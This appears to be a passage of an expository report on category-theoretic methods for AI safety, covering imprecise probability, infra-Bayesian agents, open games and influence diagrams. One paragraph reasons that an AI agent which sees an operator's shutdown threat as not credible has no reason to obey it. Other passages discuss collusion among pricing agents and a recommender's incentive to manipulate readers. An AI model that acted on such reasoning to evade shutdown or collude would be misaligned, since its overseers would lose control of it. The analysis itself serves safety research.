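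The discard rule matters when two quantities have a common effect. Suppose a lamp lights if either of two unrelated pumps fails. If nobody looks at the lamp, we can discard its output and erase its box, which leaves the pumps unconnected and so independent. If someone sees the lamp light up, its box has to stay, and it connects the pumps. If they then learn that pump 1 is working, they know that pump 2 has failed. Statisticians have read independence off graphs in this way since the 1980s, and category theorists have extended the method to every Markov category that has conditional probabilities. For ordinary probabilities, the categorical version mainly restates a known technique more neatly.

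A string diagram shows no order between unconnected boxes, so drawing models that contain unknown choices this way requires a theory in which the order of unconnected steps makes no difference.

### Why sets and probabilities do not combine easily

Programmers often handle uncertain outcomes with a monad, which defines what a package of outcomes is, how to wrap up a single certain outcome, and how to chain steps whose results come in packages. When outcomes depend on chance, a package is a probability distribution and chaining takes weighted averages. If a spare part arrives on time with probability 0.8, and the repair succeeds with probability 0.9 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't, the probability of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. When outcomes depend on unknown choices, a package is a set of possible outcomes and chaining takes the union of the resulting sets.

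Combining the two monads in the usual way requires a distributive law, a uniform rule that turns a distribution over sets (a coin toss followed by an unknown choice) into a set of distributions and respects the chaining of both monads. Varacca and Winskel prove in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism* that no such law exists. *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets* (2021) credits the observation to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin.

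The obvious rule picks one outcome from the set for each side of the coin. Suppose we toss a coin, ignore the result, and let the unknown process output heads or tails. The toss is irrelevant, so there should be two possibilities, certain heads and certain tails. But the rule also lets the process output heads for one side of the coin and tails for the other, which adds a 50–50 mixture as a third possibility.

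Varacca and Winskel restore the distributive law by dropping one of the usual laws of probability, that a choice between two identical options is the same as no choice. Their packages therefore record every toss, even the irrelevant ones. The more common remedy is to require each package to contain every mixture of its members, which makes it a convex set of distributions. Statisticians call a closed convex set of distributions a credal set, and the study of such sets is called imprecise probability.

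Convex sets give the right answers in the coin example. If the process picks before the toss, the probability of a match is 1/2, and if it picks after, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. But the result then depends on the order of the steps, so we can't draw them side by side with no wire between them.

### Naming the unknown choices

A cleverer monad of the same kind would not help, as Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show with a chain of small changes to a program. Their argument also works for the coin. Start with the blind process:

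1. The process picks, then the coin lands, then we compare the two.
2. Neither step uses the other's result, so we may swap them. The coin lands, then the process picks.
3. The process picks whatever the coin shows, so we may write the pick separately under "if heads" and under "if tails".

The program now has an unknown pick in each branch, exactly like a program for a process whose pick can depend on the coin flip. Each change follows a rule that programmers rely on, but together they widen the range from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1.

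Their remedy is to give each unknown choice a name. The blind process makes one choice, a. When we move it into the two branches, it is still called a in both, so it must come out the same way in both. The process that sees the coin makes a choice a if the coin shows heads and a separate choice b if it shows tails. A program with unknown choices now gives one ordinary distribution for each setting of the names:

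| Process | Setting of the names | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | a = heads | 1/2 |
| Blind | a = tails | 1/2 |
| Sees the coin | a = heads, b = heads | 1/2 |
| Sees the coin | a = heads, b = tails | 1 |
| Sees the coin | a = tails, b = heads | 0 |
| Sees the coin | a = tails, b = tails | 1/2 |

The process may also choose its setting at random, which gives every value between the extremes. A package of outcomes in X with names A is a function from the settings 2^A to the distributions D(X). Each package is labelled with a list of its names, and joining two packages combines their lists, after renaming any name that appears in both by accident. A monad with such labels is called graded. With these labels, the order of unconnected steps does not matter, and all the rules for copying and discarding hold.

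Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their bounds are never wider than those of convex sets, and sometimes narrower. If we summarise the blind process as a convex set before joining it to the coin, the set allows a match or a mismatch for heads and likewise for tails, so the probability of a match ranges from 0 to 1. If we keep the name until the end, the probability is 1/2. Summarising as a convex set is a lax map of the kind described earlier, and it can overstate the uncertainty but never understate it. Liell-Cock and Staton also prove that the names record no unnecessary distinctions, since any theory that treats more programs as equal must either confuse different convex sets or give up some of the rules for combining programs.

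Giving an unknown a name can help when separate models depend on it. Suppose a power grid fails with probability 5% in a harsh winter and 1% in a mild one, while a reservoir runs dry with probability 1% in a harsh winter and 5% in a mild one. The probability of a harsh winter is unknown. If we summarise each model as a range from 1% to 5% and add the ranges, the expected number of failures is between 0.02 and 0.10. If both models refer to the unknown winter by the same name, the expected number is exactly 0.06, because the two probabilities add up to 6% in either winter.

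But a wrong name gives a wrong bound, which can be dangerous. If an engineer gives a single name to an attacker who can see the coin, the calculation returns exactly 1/2 when the true answer may be 1. The theory requires the engineer to state what the unknown process can observe, in a place where an auditor can read it, but someone still has to check whether the statement is true.

In the later paper *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) draw the names as extra wires in a diagram, for a variant of the theory that also allows conditioning on evidence.

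### Random functions and quasi-Borel spaces

The examples so far have finitely many outcomes. Temperatures and flows take a continuum of values, so defining probabilities for them starts with choosing which sets of values have a probability. Mathematicians call these sets measurable. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that produce those outputs also form a measurable set.

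This approach works for numbers but has a problem with functions. A world model may contain a random function, such as an unknown demand curve. Using it requires an evaluation step that takes a function f and an input x and returns f(x). In 1961 Robert Aumann proved that no choice of measurable sets on the collection of all measurable functions from numbers to numbers makes this step measurable. Roughly, mathematicians build measurable sets from intervals in successive rounds. If the evaluation step were measurable, one limit on the number of rounds would hold for every function, but for any such limit, some function needs more rounds.

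In 2017 Chris Heunen, Ohad Kammar, Sam Staton and Hongseok Yang avoided the problem by defining spaces differently. Their quasi-Borel spaces come with a list of permitted ways to produce a random element, instead of a list of measurable sets. Each way is a function α that takes a random real number r and returns an element of the space. The list must satisfy three conditions:

- It contains every constant function.
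- If α is on the list, so is the result of first transforming r by a measurable function and then applying α.
- If we cut the real line into countably many measurable pieces and use a listed function on each piece, the combined function is also on the list.

A map between two such spaces is any function that turns listed random elements into listed random elements. For a space of functions, a random element α is on the list if the rule that takes r and x to α(r)(x) is such a map. Evaluation, which applies a function to an argument, is therefore a map by definition.

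For example, let r be a random number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and let α(r) be the function that maps x units of heating to a temperature of 20 + rx. At x = 10, the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 30. The input x can also be random. An engineer could handle this function without quasi-Borel spaces, because the single number r describes it completely. The spaces are useful for a modelling language in which any model may take other models as inputs, because nobody knows in advance how many numbers will be enough to describe a function.

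Kammar led an ARIA project to design such a language. According to ARIA's description, which Baez quotes, the project would connect with other teams' formalisms either by embedding them in this language or, as with imprecise probability, by embedding the language in them. Liell-Cock and Staton also suggest quasi-Borel spaces as a way to extend their theory to functions. Their theory covers only finite sets of outcomes and programs without unbounded loops, so it does not yet apply to continuous quantities such as the temperature of a tank.

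### Infra-Bayesianism

ARIA also funded infra-Bayesianism, a different approach to Knightian uncertainty that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. It concerns agents whose surroundings are too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. In an abstract for a talk at the University of Sydney, Kosoy argues that this is true of almost every real-world phenomenon. Ordinary Bayesian updating can then make an agent confident in a false hypothesis. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses may describe only part of the world and leave the rest unknown. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the plan whose worst expected result is best.

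This kind of caution can make an agent abandon a good plan. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are green or blue in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws a ball and the agent wins £1 if it is blue. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball is not blue, bets on red or green, and wins £1 if the bet is right. Planning to bet on green wins with probability exactly 2/3, because the agent wins if the ball is either green or blue. Planning to bet on red might win with a probability of only 1/3, if the urn has no blue balls. A cautious agent therefore plans to bet on green.

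Now the agent hears that the ball is not blue. If it updates each possible urn separately by Bayes' rule, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of green lies between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches its bet, even though it had foreseen this announcement.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents the switch by adding a number to each distribution. A hypothesis is a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ is a weight and b is an offset. A pair values a plan with result f at

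λE_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the average of f under μ. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent removes them from the distribution and adds to b whatever it expected to win from them. Suppose a share p of the balls is blue. After the announcement, b = p, the weight on red is 1/3 and the weight on green is 2/3 − p. Betting on green is worth (2/3 − p) + p = 2/3 for every p. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + p, which may be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

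Liell-Cock and Staton update each setting of the names separately, so in their system the probability of red would range from 1/3 to 1. Their update describes how likely red is now, whereas the infra-Bayesian update is meant for deciding what to do, so it depends on what the agent stood to win in cases that didn't happen. Infra-Bayesianism also focuses less on joining models. It combines alternatives by taking the union of their sets, without names, so models summarised separately could lose the information that they depend on the same unknown winter.

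The theory has led to guarantees about learning. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm has an unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it every round. Regret is measured against the best reward the agent can guarantee. If one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives between 0.4 and 0.9, the best guaranteed reward is 0.5, so an agent that always chooses the first arm has no regret, even when the second would have given 0.9. For certain families of problems, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper bound on its regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) also measures a learner against a worst-case value, and notes that this is an easier target than the best choice in hindsight. ARIA lists Kosoy's project as closed.

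### What runs as code

The group that discussed uncertainty at ARIA's 2024 Birmingham workshop left open how to implement names and whether they would bring any practical benefit. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) answers the first question with a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. The names are part of each program's type, and the compiler rejects any program that joins two pieces using the same name, with the message "Duplicate Knightian name". This check, which comes directly from the graded monad, prevents two unknowns from becoming linked by accident.

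In one example, a robot tries to move forward twice, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The library computes that the robot reaches the end with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. In another example, the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host who knows where the prize is must sometimes choose which of two doors to open, and nobody knows how he chooses. The library computes that a contestant who switches doors wins with probability 2/3 however the host chooses.

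The library calculates such bounds with binary decision diagrams, a standard data structure that probabilistic programming languages already used. An unknown choice is a variable whose probability the program leaves open. With k unknown choices, an exact calculation goes through 2^k settings, which is about a million for 20 choices. A faster method goes through the diagram once, using ranges instead of numbers, but it doesn't keep track of repeated names. For the blind process in the coin example, it would return the range 0 to 1. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest it as a quick check before a slower calculation.

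Other researchers had already written software for related problems without the theory of named choices. In 2000 Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean described Markov decision processes that use ranges instead of exact probabilities, and the robot is one example. In 2026 Tobias Gürtler and Benjamin Kaminski released noDice, which adds unknown choices without names to an existing probabilistic language. Liell-Cock and Staton credit it with state-of-the-art algorithms, but point out that without names programmers cannot freely reorder independent steps.

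*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent implemented in code. The work was supported by the research programme SPAR, not by ARIA. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In a setting with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where one box contains a million dollars only if a predictor foresaw that the agent would leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The predictor responds to the agent's plan much as the unknown process responds to a coin it can see.

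The published examples for the library and the agent are puzzles, urns, one-step decisions and a robot with three positions. None of them bounds a risk in a model of a real plant, power grid or epidemic. In the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann still lists models with imprecise probabilities among the kinds of system it hopes to reach. Named choices would be most useful in a joined model whose parts depend on the same few unknowns, like the grid and the reservoir. A good test would be to take such a model from practice and see whether names give a bound narrow enough to settle a decision that ordinary ranges leave open.

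## What are open games, and can they analyse interacting AI agents?

An AI agent that sets prices or bids in an auction has goals, unlike the tanks, disturbances and coin tosses in the earlier examples. It chooses partly by predicting what others will do, while they try to predict its choices. Game theory is the study of such situations. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

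In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. A single agent who controlled both moves and wanted the highest total would have both players cooperate.

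As the example suggests, we can't work out the best move for each part of a game and then combine the results. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) note in *Compositional Game Theory* that the equilibria of a joined game need not be made up of equilibria of its parts. A list of equilibria, like Alice's yes or no about the three linked points, carries too little information to combine. The paper's remedy is again to record more, so an open game describes how its players would respond in any surroundings, not just which strategies are equilibria in one of them.

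### The components of an open game

An open game is a piece of a game with an interface on each side. Its players observe something from a set X and make a move from a set Y. A payoff from a set R comes back to them, and they may pass a payoff from a set S back to players who moved earlier. The open game itself has four components:

- a set Σ of strategies
- a play function P, where P(σ, x) is the move that strategy σ makes after observing x
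- a backward function C, where C(σ, x, r) is the payoff passed to earlier players when the payoff r comes back
- a best-response relation B, which depends on the context

For each strategy, P and C form a lens, with moves going forward and payoffs coming back.

A context is a pair (x, k). The observation x sums up the past, and the function k from Y to R gives the payoff of each possible move. This function represents the rest of the game, including other players, whose strategies stay fixed. In a given context, B contains the pair (σ, σ′) if σ′ is a best response for each player when everyone else follows σ. A strategy is an equilibrium in that context if it is a best response to itself.

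The basic building block is a decision by one player. Suppose the player observes x and then chooses a or b, and k gives the payoff of each choice. If k(a) = 3 and k(b) = 5, a strategy is a best response if it chooses b after observing x. Ghani and colleagues also allow players who don't maximise a number. A player can follow any rule that picks out acceptable moves once k is known, such as making the same choice as someone else, or a different one. The theory needs this generality to treat a group of players as a single player, because two maximisers together may not maximise anything, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

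### Joining open games

When two open games run at the same time, we find each game's context by fixing the other's strategy. Suppose both prisoners plan to defect. Player 1 then faces k₁(cooperate) = 0 and k₁(defect) = 1, so defecting is a best response, and the same holds for player 2. If both plan to cooperate, player 1 faces k₁(cooperate) = 2 and k₁(defect) = 3, so cooperating is not a best response.

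Joining games in sequence is harder because the earlier players care about what the later ones will do. Let G be a game from (X, S) to (Y, R), and let H be a later game from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). A strategy for the joined game is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. In the context (x, k), the pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if

(σ, σ′) ∈ B_G(x, k′) and

(τ, τ′) ∈ B_H(P_G(σ, x), k),

where

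k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

The function k′ gives the value to G of each move y. If G makes the move y, then H responds with P_H(τ, y), the surroundings return the payoff k(P_H(τ, y)), and the backward function C_H turns this into a payoff for G. So the first condition is that the players in G respond well, given that H keeps to τ. The second condition is that the players in H respond well to G's actual move, P_G(σ, x). Their payoff function is still k because G has already moved.

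These rules are a compositionality theorem in the earlier sense, where the record of each part is its best-response relation. Ghani and colleagues show that ordinary simultaneous and sequential games have the same equilibria as in the classical theory when they are built from single decisions in this way.

Open games form a category only if we ignore differences in how strategies are labelled, as with the three tanks. Ghani and colleagues therefore count two open games as equal if their strategies match up and behave alike. By this definition, the two-player prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which one player chooses the largest of four numbers. The prisoner's dilemma has four pairs of moves and the other game has four numbers, and in each game one option is always the best response. A double category of open games avoids this problem.

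### The entry game

An entrant firm decides whether to enter a market. The incumbent firm sees the decision and, if the entrant comes in, either accommodates it or fights a price war. The payoffs, with the entrant's first, are (0, 2) if the entrant stays out, (1, 1) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates it, and (−1, −1) if it enters and the incumbent fights.

Let G be the entrant's decision, and let H be the incumbent's decision together with the payoff rules. The incumbent's strategy is a plan for what to do after entry. Formally, it also needs a plan for when the entrant stays out, but that plan affects nobody's payoff. Nothing comes after H, so its backward function sends the entrant its payoff. Under either plan, k′(out) = 0, while k′(in) is 1 if the incumbent plans to accommodate and −1 if it plans to fight. The table applies the two conditions to each pair of strategies.

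| Entrant | Incumbent's plan | Is the entrant's move best? | Is the incumbent's plan best after that move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | Accommodate | Yes, 1 against 0 | Yes, 1 against −1 |
| In | Fight | No, −1 against 0 | No, −1 against 1 |
| Out | Accommodate | No, 0 against 1 | Yes, 2 either way |
| Out | Fight | Yes, 0 against −1 | Yes, 2 either way |

The game has two equilibria. In one, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates it. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. But if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating, so it would not carry out the threat.

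The rule admits this equilibrium because it checks H only after the move that G actually makes. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent never uses its plan to fight, so the plan doesn't lower its payoff. A stricter rule would check the incumbent's plan after every possible move, and would reject the plan to fight. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes the stricter test subgame perfect. Hedges, Shprits and colleagues (2016), in *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory*, describe the equilibria of open games as subgame perfect, but under the rule above they are only Nash equilibria. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019), in *Bayesian open games*, say this explicitly, and note that subgame perfection needs another way of combining games.

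Such threats could matter for the oversight of AI agents. Suppose an operator says it will shut down any agent that breaks a rule, though doing so would leave the operator worse off than tolerating the breach. If an agent believes the threat, it obeys, and the two strategies pass the Nash test. But an agent that works out that the operator would be worse off has no reason to obey. A safety guarantee from an open game would therefore need the stricter test.

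### Chance and private information

The first open games had no randomness, and every player knew all the payoffs. The lack of randomness excludes matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If either player's choice is predictable, the other can exploit it, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities.

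Letting lenses produce random results is not a sound way to add chance, because the formula for chaining two lenses uses the forward map of the first one twice, once to pass the observation on and once more on the way back. If the entrant tosses a coin to decide, the coin is tossed again on the way back instead of the first result being copied. The entrant might then enter on the way forward and stay out on the way back, so its payoff would belong to a different game from the one the incumbent played.

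Bolt and colleagues solve the problem with a kind of lens, due to Mitchell Riley, that has a memory. On the forward pass it produces a move and a record of what happened, and on the backward pass it reads that record instead of tossing again. Their contexts also contain a hidden state, which affects the payoffs although the players may not see it.

The sale of a used car illustrates the role of the hidden state. Half of the cars are good, worth £1,000 to the buyer and £800 to the dealer, and half are bad, worth £200 to the buyer and £100 to the dealer. The price is £500, and only the dealer knows which cars are good. If the dealer offers every car, a car is worth £600 to the buyer on average, so the buyer gains £100 on average by buying. But the dealer does better by keeping the good cars, in which case every car on offer is bad and the buyer loses £300 by buying. The buyer sees a car for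 sale at £500 in both cases, but the dealer's strategy changes the probabilities of the hidden states. The buyer should therefore refuse, as in the classical analysis.

Bolt and colleagues prove that their version captures exactly the games of incomplete information that John Harsanyi analysed in the 1960s. The category theory was difficult, but they present the work as removing a limitation of open games and acknowledge that classical game theory already dealt with these complications.

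### Categorical cybernetics

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) places open games in a larger family of systems that interact with their surroundings in both directions while a controller adjusts a parameter to meet an objective. The parameter is a strategy in a game and the set of weights in a neural network. A neural network has the same two-way form as a lens because its forward pass computes an output and its backward pass returns corrections.

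The paper combines such a family of two-way processes with a rule for choosing among parameters. Each combination determines an open game, but not every open game arises this way, and the paper presents the narrower definition as an improvement. It also separates a player's goal from the route by which information and payoffs reach that player, so a modeller can change one without changing the other.

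This separation also let researchers train agents with software for checking equilibria. Suppose a machine earns £1 a day, and each pound earned tomorrow counts for £0.90 today. The lens for one day passes the machine's state forward, takes a value v for tomorrow and returns today's value, 1 + 0.9v. Starting from a value of 0 and chaining on one day at a time gives £1, £1.90, £2.71 and so on, approaching £10. This is value iteration, a standard method for planning and reinforcement learning. According to CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), its researchers had this method working in 2019, but the theory that explains it took several more years.

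### What the software checks

Jules Hedges, who helped invent open games, co-founded CyberCat, the nonprofit behind these experiments. CyberCat calls the Open Game Engine its flagship software. Modellers describe a game in an extension of the programming language Haskell and must propose a strategy for each player, because the engine only checks strategies. It works out whether any player could do better by changing their own strategy. For each player who could, it reports the move, the payoff, the best alternative and what the player could and could not observe.

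*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) uses the engine to compare ways of sharing irrigation water in Nepal. In the simplest version, three farmers along a canal share 10 units of water, and each can take 2 units or flood their field with 5. If all three take 2, the engine reports that any one of them could get 5 by flooding instead. If all three flood their fields, nobody can do better by switching, because the first two already get 5 and nothing is left for the third.

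The next version adds a monitor, who earns a share of the water and punishes flooding. With a pay rate of 0.2 and a punishment rate of 0.7, the engine finds an equilibrium in which the monitor works and every farmer takes 2 units. If only the third farmer floods, they end up with 0.5 instead of 1.6. Frey and colleagues added one mechanism at a time and found that no single one made equal sharing stable. They had to combine several kinds of incentive to make it the only equilibrium. This finding applies to a model of a single season, whereas actual farmers meet again every year.

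Most documented uses of open games outside universities concern blockchains, which are shared records kept on many computers run by parties that don't trust one another. CyberCat Institute's *A software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) describes a model of a protocol in which a proposer suggests the next block of the record and validators vote on it. The difficult cases arise when the proposer and the validators have different information about the state of the record. Open games suit this problem because they can take input from their surroundings, so the modellers supplied the conflicting information through the context and analysed a single round without simulating how the conflict develops over time.

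The consultancy 20squares, which Hedges also co-founded, used the engine to study auctions in which specialist companies assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have them included in the record. Its *Auction Simulations under PBS* (2022) sets out the questions, such as whether one builder with privileged access to transactions could come to dominate. 20squares completed the project and published a documented model that can simulate several kinds of auction and check strategies in them, but the announcement gives no conclusion about dominance. CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* reports that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest blockchains, has also funded work on contracts that run as programs.

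The most ambitious application is a pilot project on ticket prices with a major airline. CyberCat expects open games to do better than traditional models here because connecting flights naturally give the market a compositional structure. The researchers can fix one airline's pricing policy and train the best response to it, with strong guarantees that training will converge. They can also train both policies at once, which has few guarantees but, in their experience, usually works well. As of June 2025, they had published no figures comparing the results with those of other methods.

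*Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, 2025) presents CheckMate, a tool that automates game-theoretic security analysis and also analyses protocols piece by piece so that it scales better. It is a natural competitor to the engine, since both check whether participants have a reason to depart from a protocol.

### What does composition save?

In a talk summary published by the Foresight Institute, Hedges calls compositional game theory "inherently scalable" and the traditional ways of writing games down unsuitable for anything larger than toy problems. The claim has some merit. If ten players move in turn, each choosing between two moves and seeing all the earlier ones, the game tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings, whereas the string diagram has ten decisions and a rule for the payoffs.

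The diagram is a shorter description of the game, but its strategies and best responses are exactly those of the tree. To check a proposed equilibrium, we can play the game once as planned and once more for each player's alternative move, which takes 11 plays. Any program that calculates payoffs from a formula can do this, with or without category theory. To exclude empty threats as well, we have to check all 1,023 points at which a player might have to choose.

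Narrow interfaces reduce the number of checks. Suppose each player sees only the previous move, and each payoff depends only on neighbouring moves. Then the first player has one situation to consider and the other nine have two each, so 19 checks are enough even for the stricter test. Open games represent this structure directly, because a later game receives only what the earlier one passes on. Game theorists can get the same reduction by working backwards through a small set of states, as planning algorithms do.

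A context describes only one exact environment, including everyone else's fixed strategies, whereas each of the tanks' contracts covers a whole range of inflows. If one distant player changes strategy, k changes, and the check has to be repeated. We also cannot work out the best responses in all contexts beforehand and store them in a table, because k assigns real numbers to moves and there are infinitely many ways to do that. Some strategies are best in a whole class of contexts, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma, and a theory of contracts for players would need to collect such cases.

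In *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, Ghani (2025) counts a strategy as approximately best, with tolerance ε, if it is exactly best for some payoffs within ε of the stated ones. For example, suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 3. With ε = 0.5, we can change both payoffs to 2.5. Neither player then gains by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is an approximate equilibrium. For simultaneous games with finitely many moves, Ghani proves that the approximate equilibria of a game made by joining smaller games are exactly those we get by approximating each part separately.

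For games played in sequence, Ghani could prove only that one of the two collections contains the other. The results also require that payoffs do not grow as they pass back through a game, since small errors could otherwise become large, as they did in the loops. Ghani uses the tolerances to define a distance between games, under which replacing one part with a similar part leaves the whole similar. This theorem would help anyone who has to replace one AI model in a group with a newer version, provided they could measure the distance between the two versions.

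Frey and colleagues, who include two of the inventors of open games, claim that open games offer a better way to represent games, which lets people build, vary and compare larger ones. They write that "classical game theory has no formal limitation that compositional game theory overcomes", and that they contribute neither new equilibria nor faster ways to find them. A large joined game may still have hundreds of equilibria.

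Their main evidence is the irrigation models. As a table, the game with three farmers has 8 outcomes and 24 payoffs, and adding the monitor doubles the outcomes to 16. A modeller would have to edit 8 of the 16 cells to change the cost of monitoring, and 7 to change the punishment. The version where the farmers take turns as monitor doesn't fit in a single table. In the string diagrams, by contrast, all three versions visibly share a structure and differ by a few boxes and wires.

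The case for open games is persuasive when the alternative is a table, but few people would write a large game as a table today. An ordinary program could also store the cost of monitoring as one number and reuse the code for a farmer. Compared with such a program, open games add a guarantee that any parts with matching interfaces will join into a well-formed game, and a diagram with an exact meaning. Frey and colleagues describe their exploration of the variants as rapid, but did not time it against another method. Hedges acknowledges in the same talk summary that the tools are still too intimidating for the economists and other specialists they are meant for.

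Ghani and colleagues pointed out that the known results about how hard it is to approximate equilibria usually concern arbitrary games, and suggested that algorithms might exploit the way a game is put together. Open games would be more useful in practice if such an algorithm could find the equilibria of a large joined game faster than general methods. With the published engine, however, the modeller or a learning algorithm has to find the equilibria.

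### Groups of AI agents

Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, survey research on interacting large language model agents. They find the field fragmented, with no unifying theory, and organise it by players, strategies, payoffs and information. Published analyses of such agents as open games are hard to find. The closest work is on pricing. CyberCat has trained competing pricing algorithms with a framework built on the engine and is investigating whether they collude.

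Pricing algorithms suit this analysis because the modeller knows their possible moves and payoffs. Both are harder to specify for language-model agents. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, poses a related research question: if we treat alignment as a game between a person and an AI agent, how well do safety measures hold up against actions that nobody listed? Suppose the entrant in the entry game has a third option, to buy the incumbent's main supplier, which gives payoffs of (3, −2) whatever the incumbent planned. Both equilibria disappear. A modeller who knows about the option can add it and run the check again, but the engine cannot detect that an option is missing.

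An agent's payoffs may be just as uncertain, because developers do not write down a language model's goals as a function. One can instead measure what the model does. If a model playing the incumbent fights in 30 of 100 trials, the entrant's average payoff from entering is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so the entrant should enter. Open games can include a player with fixed, measured behaviour alongside players who optimise. But the measurement is reliable only in situations like those in the trials, and in a joined system the other agents create the situations each agent faces.

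An equilibrium can reveal only some failures. The Nash test lets one player change strategy at a time, so it does not cover groups of agents that change together. Cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but Ghani and colleagues note that it can be one when the game is repeated indefinitely. If the players are sellers and cooperating means keeping prices high, this is collusion at the customers' expense. The original open games did not cover infinitely repeated play, which needs further ways of combining games.

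Foresight Institute's *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* summarises a talk by Lewis Hammond, who studies groups of AI agents acting for different people, called principals. Hammond distinguishes problems of control, where an agent does not do what its own principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where the agents produce a poor result for the principals as a group. One measure of cooperation problems is the price of anarchy, which divides the best possible total payoff by the total in the worst equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma where these totals are 4 and 2, it is 2. Open games could help with cooperation problems by making it easy to vary the rules under which agents interact, as with the irrigation schemes. They do little for control, because a modeller has to specify the agents' goals by hand.

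The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on multi-agent safety, excludes proposals about toy systems that do not engage with frontier models in realistic conditions, such as repeated table games and simple auctions. Most published open games would count as toy systems by this standard.

### Causal games and influence diagrams

Safety researchers have more often used influence diagrams than open games to study strategic questions. An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision means that the person deciding can see the node it comes from, and any other arrow means that one node directly affects another. A causal game is an influence diagram with several players whose arrows are read as causes, which lets us ask what would happen if somebody intervened.

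Suppose the entrant stays out because it expects the incumbent to fight, and a regulator then forces the incumbent to accommodate. The entrant still stays out if it learns of this only after settling on its strategy, giving payoffs of (0, 2), but it enters if it learns beforehand, giving payoffs of (1, 1). Causal games distinguish these two cases. An open-game modeller can also analyse both by replacing the incumbent with a fixed function that always accommodates, then either keeping or recomputing the entrant's strategy. Causal games also have subgames, which let an analyst reject the incumbent's empty threat to fight.

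Influence diagrams are especially useful for questions about incentives, and the Future of Life Institute's profile *Lewis Hammond* gives defining agents' incentives as a reason to study causality in games. Suppose a system recommends articles and earns a payoff for each click. Its choices affect the reader's opinions, which affect the clicks. Because a path of arrows runs from the decision through the opinions to the payoff, the system may have an incentive to change what the reader thinks. If the developers instead reward the clicks predicted from the reader's opinions before the system acted, there is no such path and so no such incentive. An analyst can establish this from the graph alone, for any payoffs and probabilities, whereas the Open Game Engine needs numbers before it can check anything. This is a large advantage when nobody knows the agent's exact payoffs.

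Open games are easier to join together than influence diagrams. An open game has an interface where another game can be attached, whereas an influence diagram usually depicts a complete situation. The diagram of an open game is also an algebraic expression. Hedges (2018), in *String diagrams for game theory*, preferred string diagrams to influence diagrams because they generalise more easily beyond ordinary probability, though the exact relationship between the two was "still to be worked out".

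Incentive analysis may not need the full theory of open games to be compositional. Whether a path runs from a decision to a payoff is the same kind of question as whether a is linked to c. If each team reports which inputs of its part can affect which outputs, and which internal quantities lie between them, anyone can combine the reports and find the paths that cross several parts. The combined reports would show possible incentives that no team could see alone, without any team having to know the others' payoffs.

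## Has category theory clarified what an agent or an abstraction is?

Open games and influence diagrams start from a list of players and the moves available to each, but it isn't always obvious where an agent stops and its surroundings begin. A company is a single agent when it signs a contract, but its sales and finance departments are agents too. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a framework for this question in October 2020, seven months before the summit on category theory and AI safety.

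*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) represents a situation as a frame, which consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a map A × E → W that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. A small frame can be written as a table in which the agent chooses the row and the environment chooses the column. The frame contains no goals or probabilities, and it doesn't predict what the agent will do. Different ways of dividing the same worlds between an agent and an environment give different frames, and Garrabrant treats none of them as the correct one.

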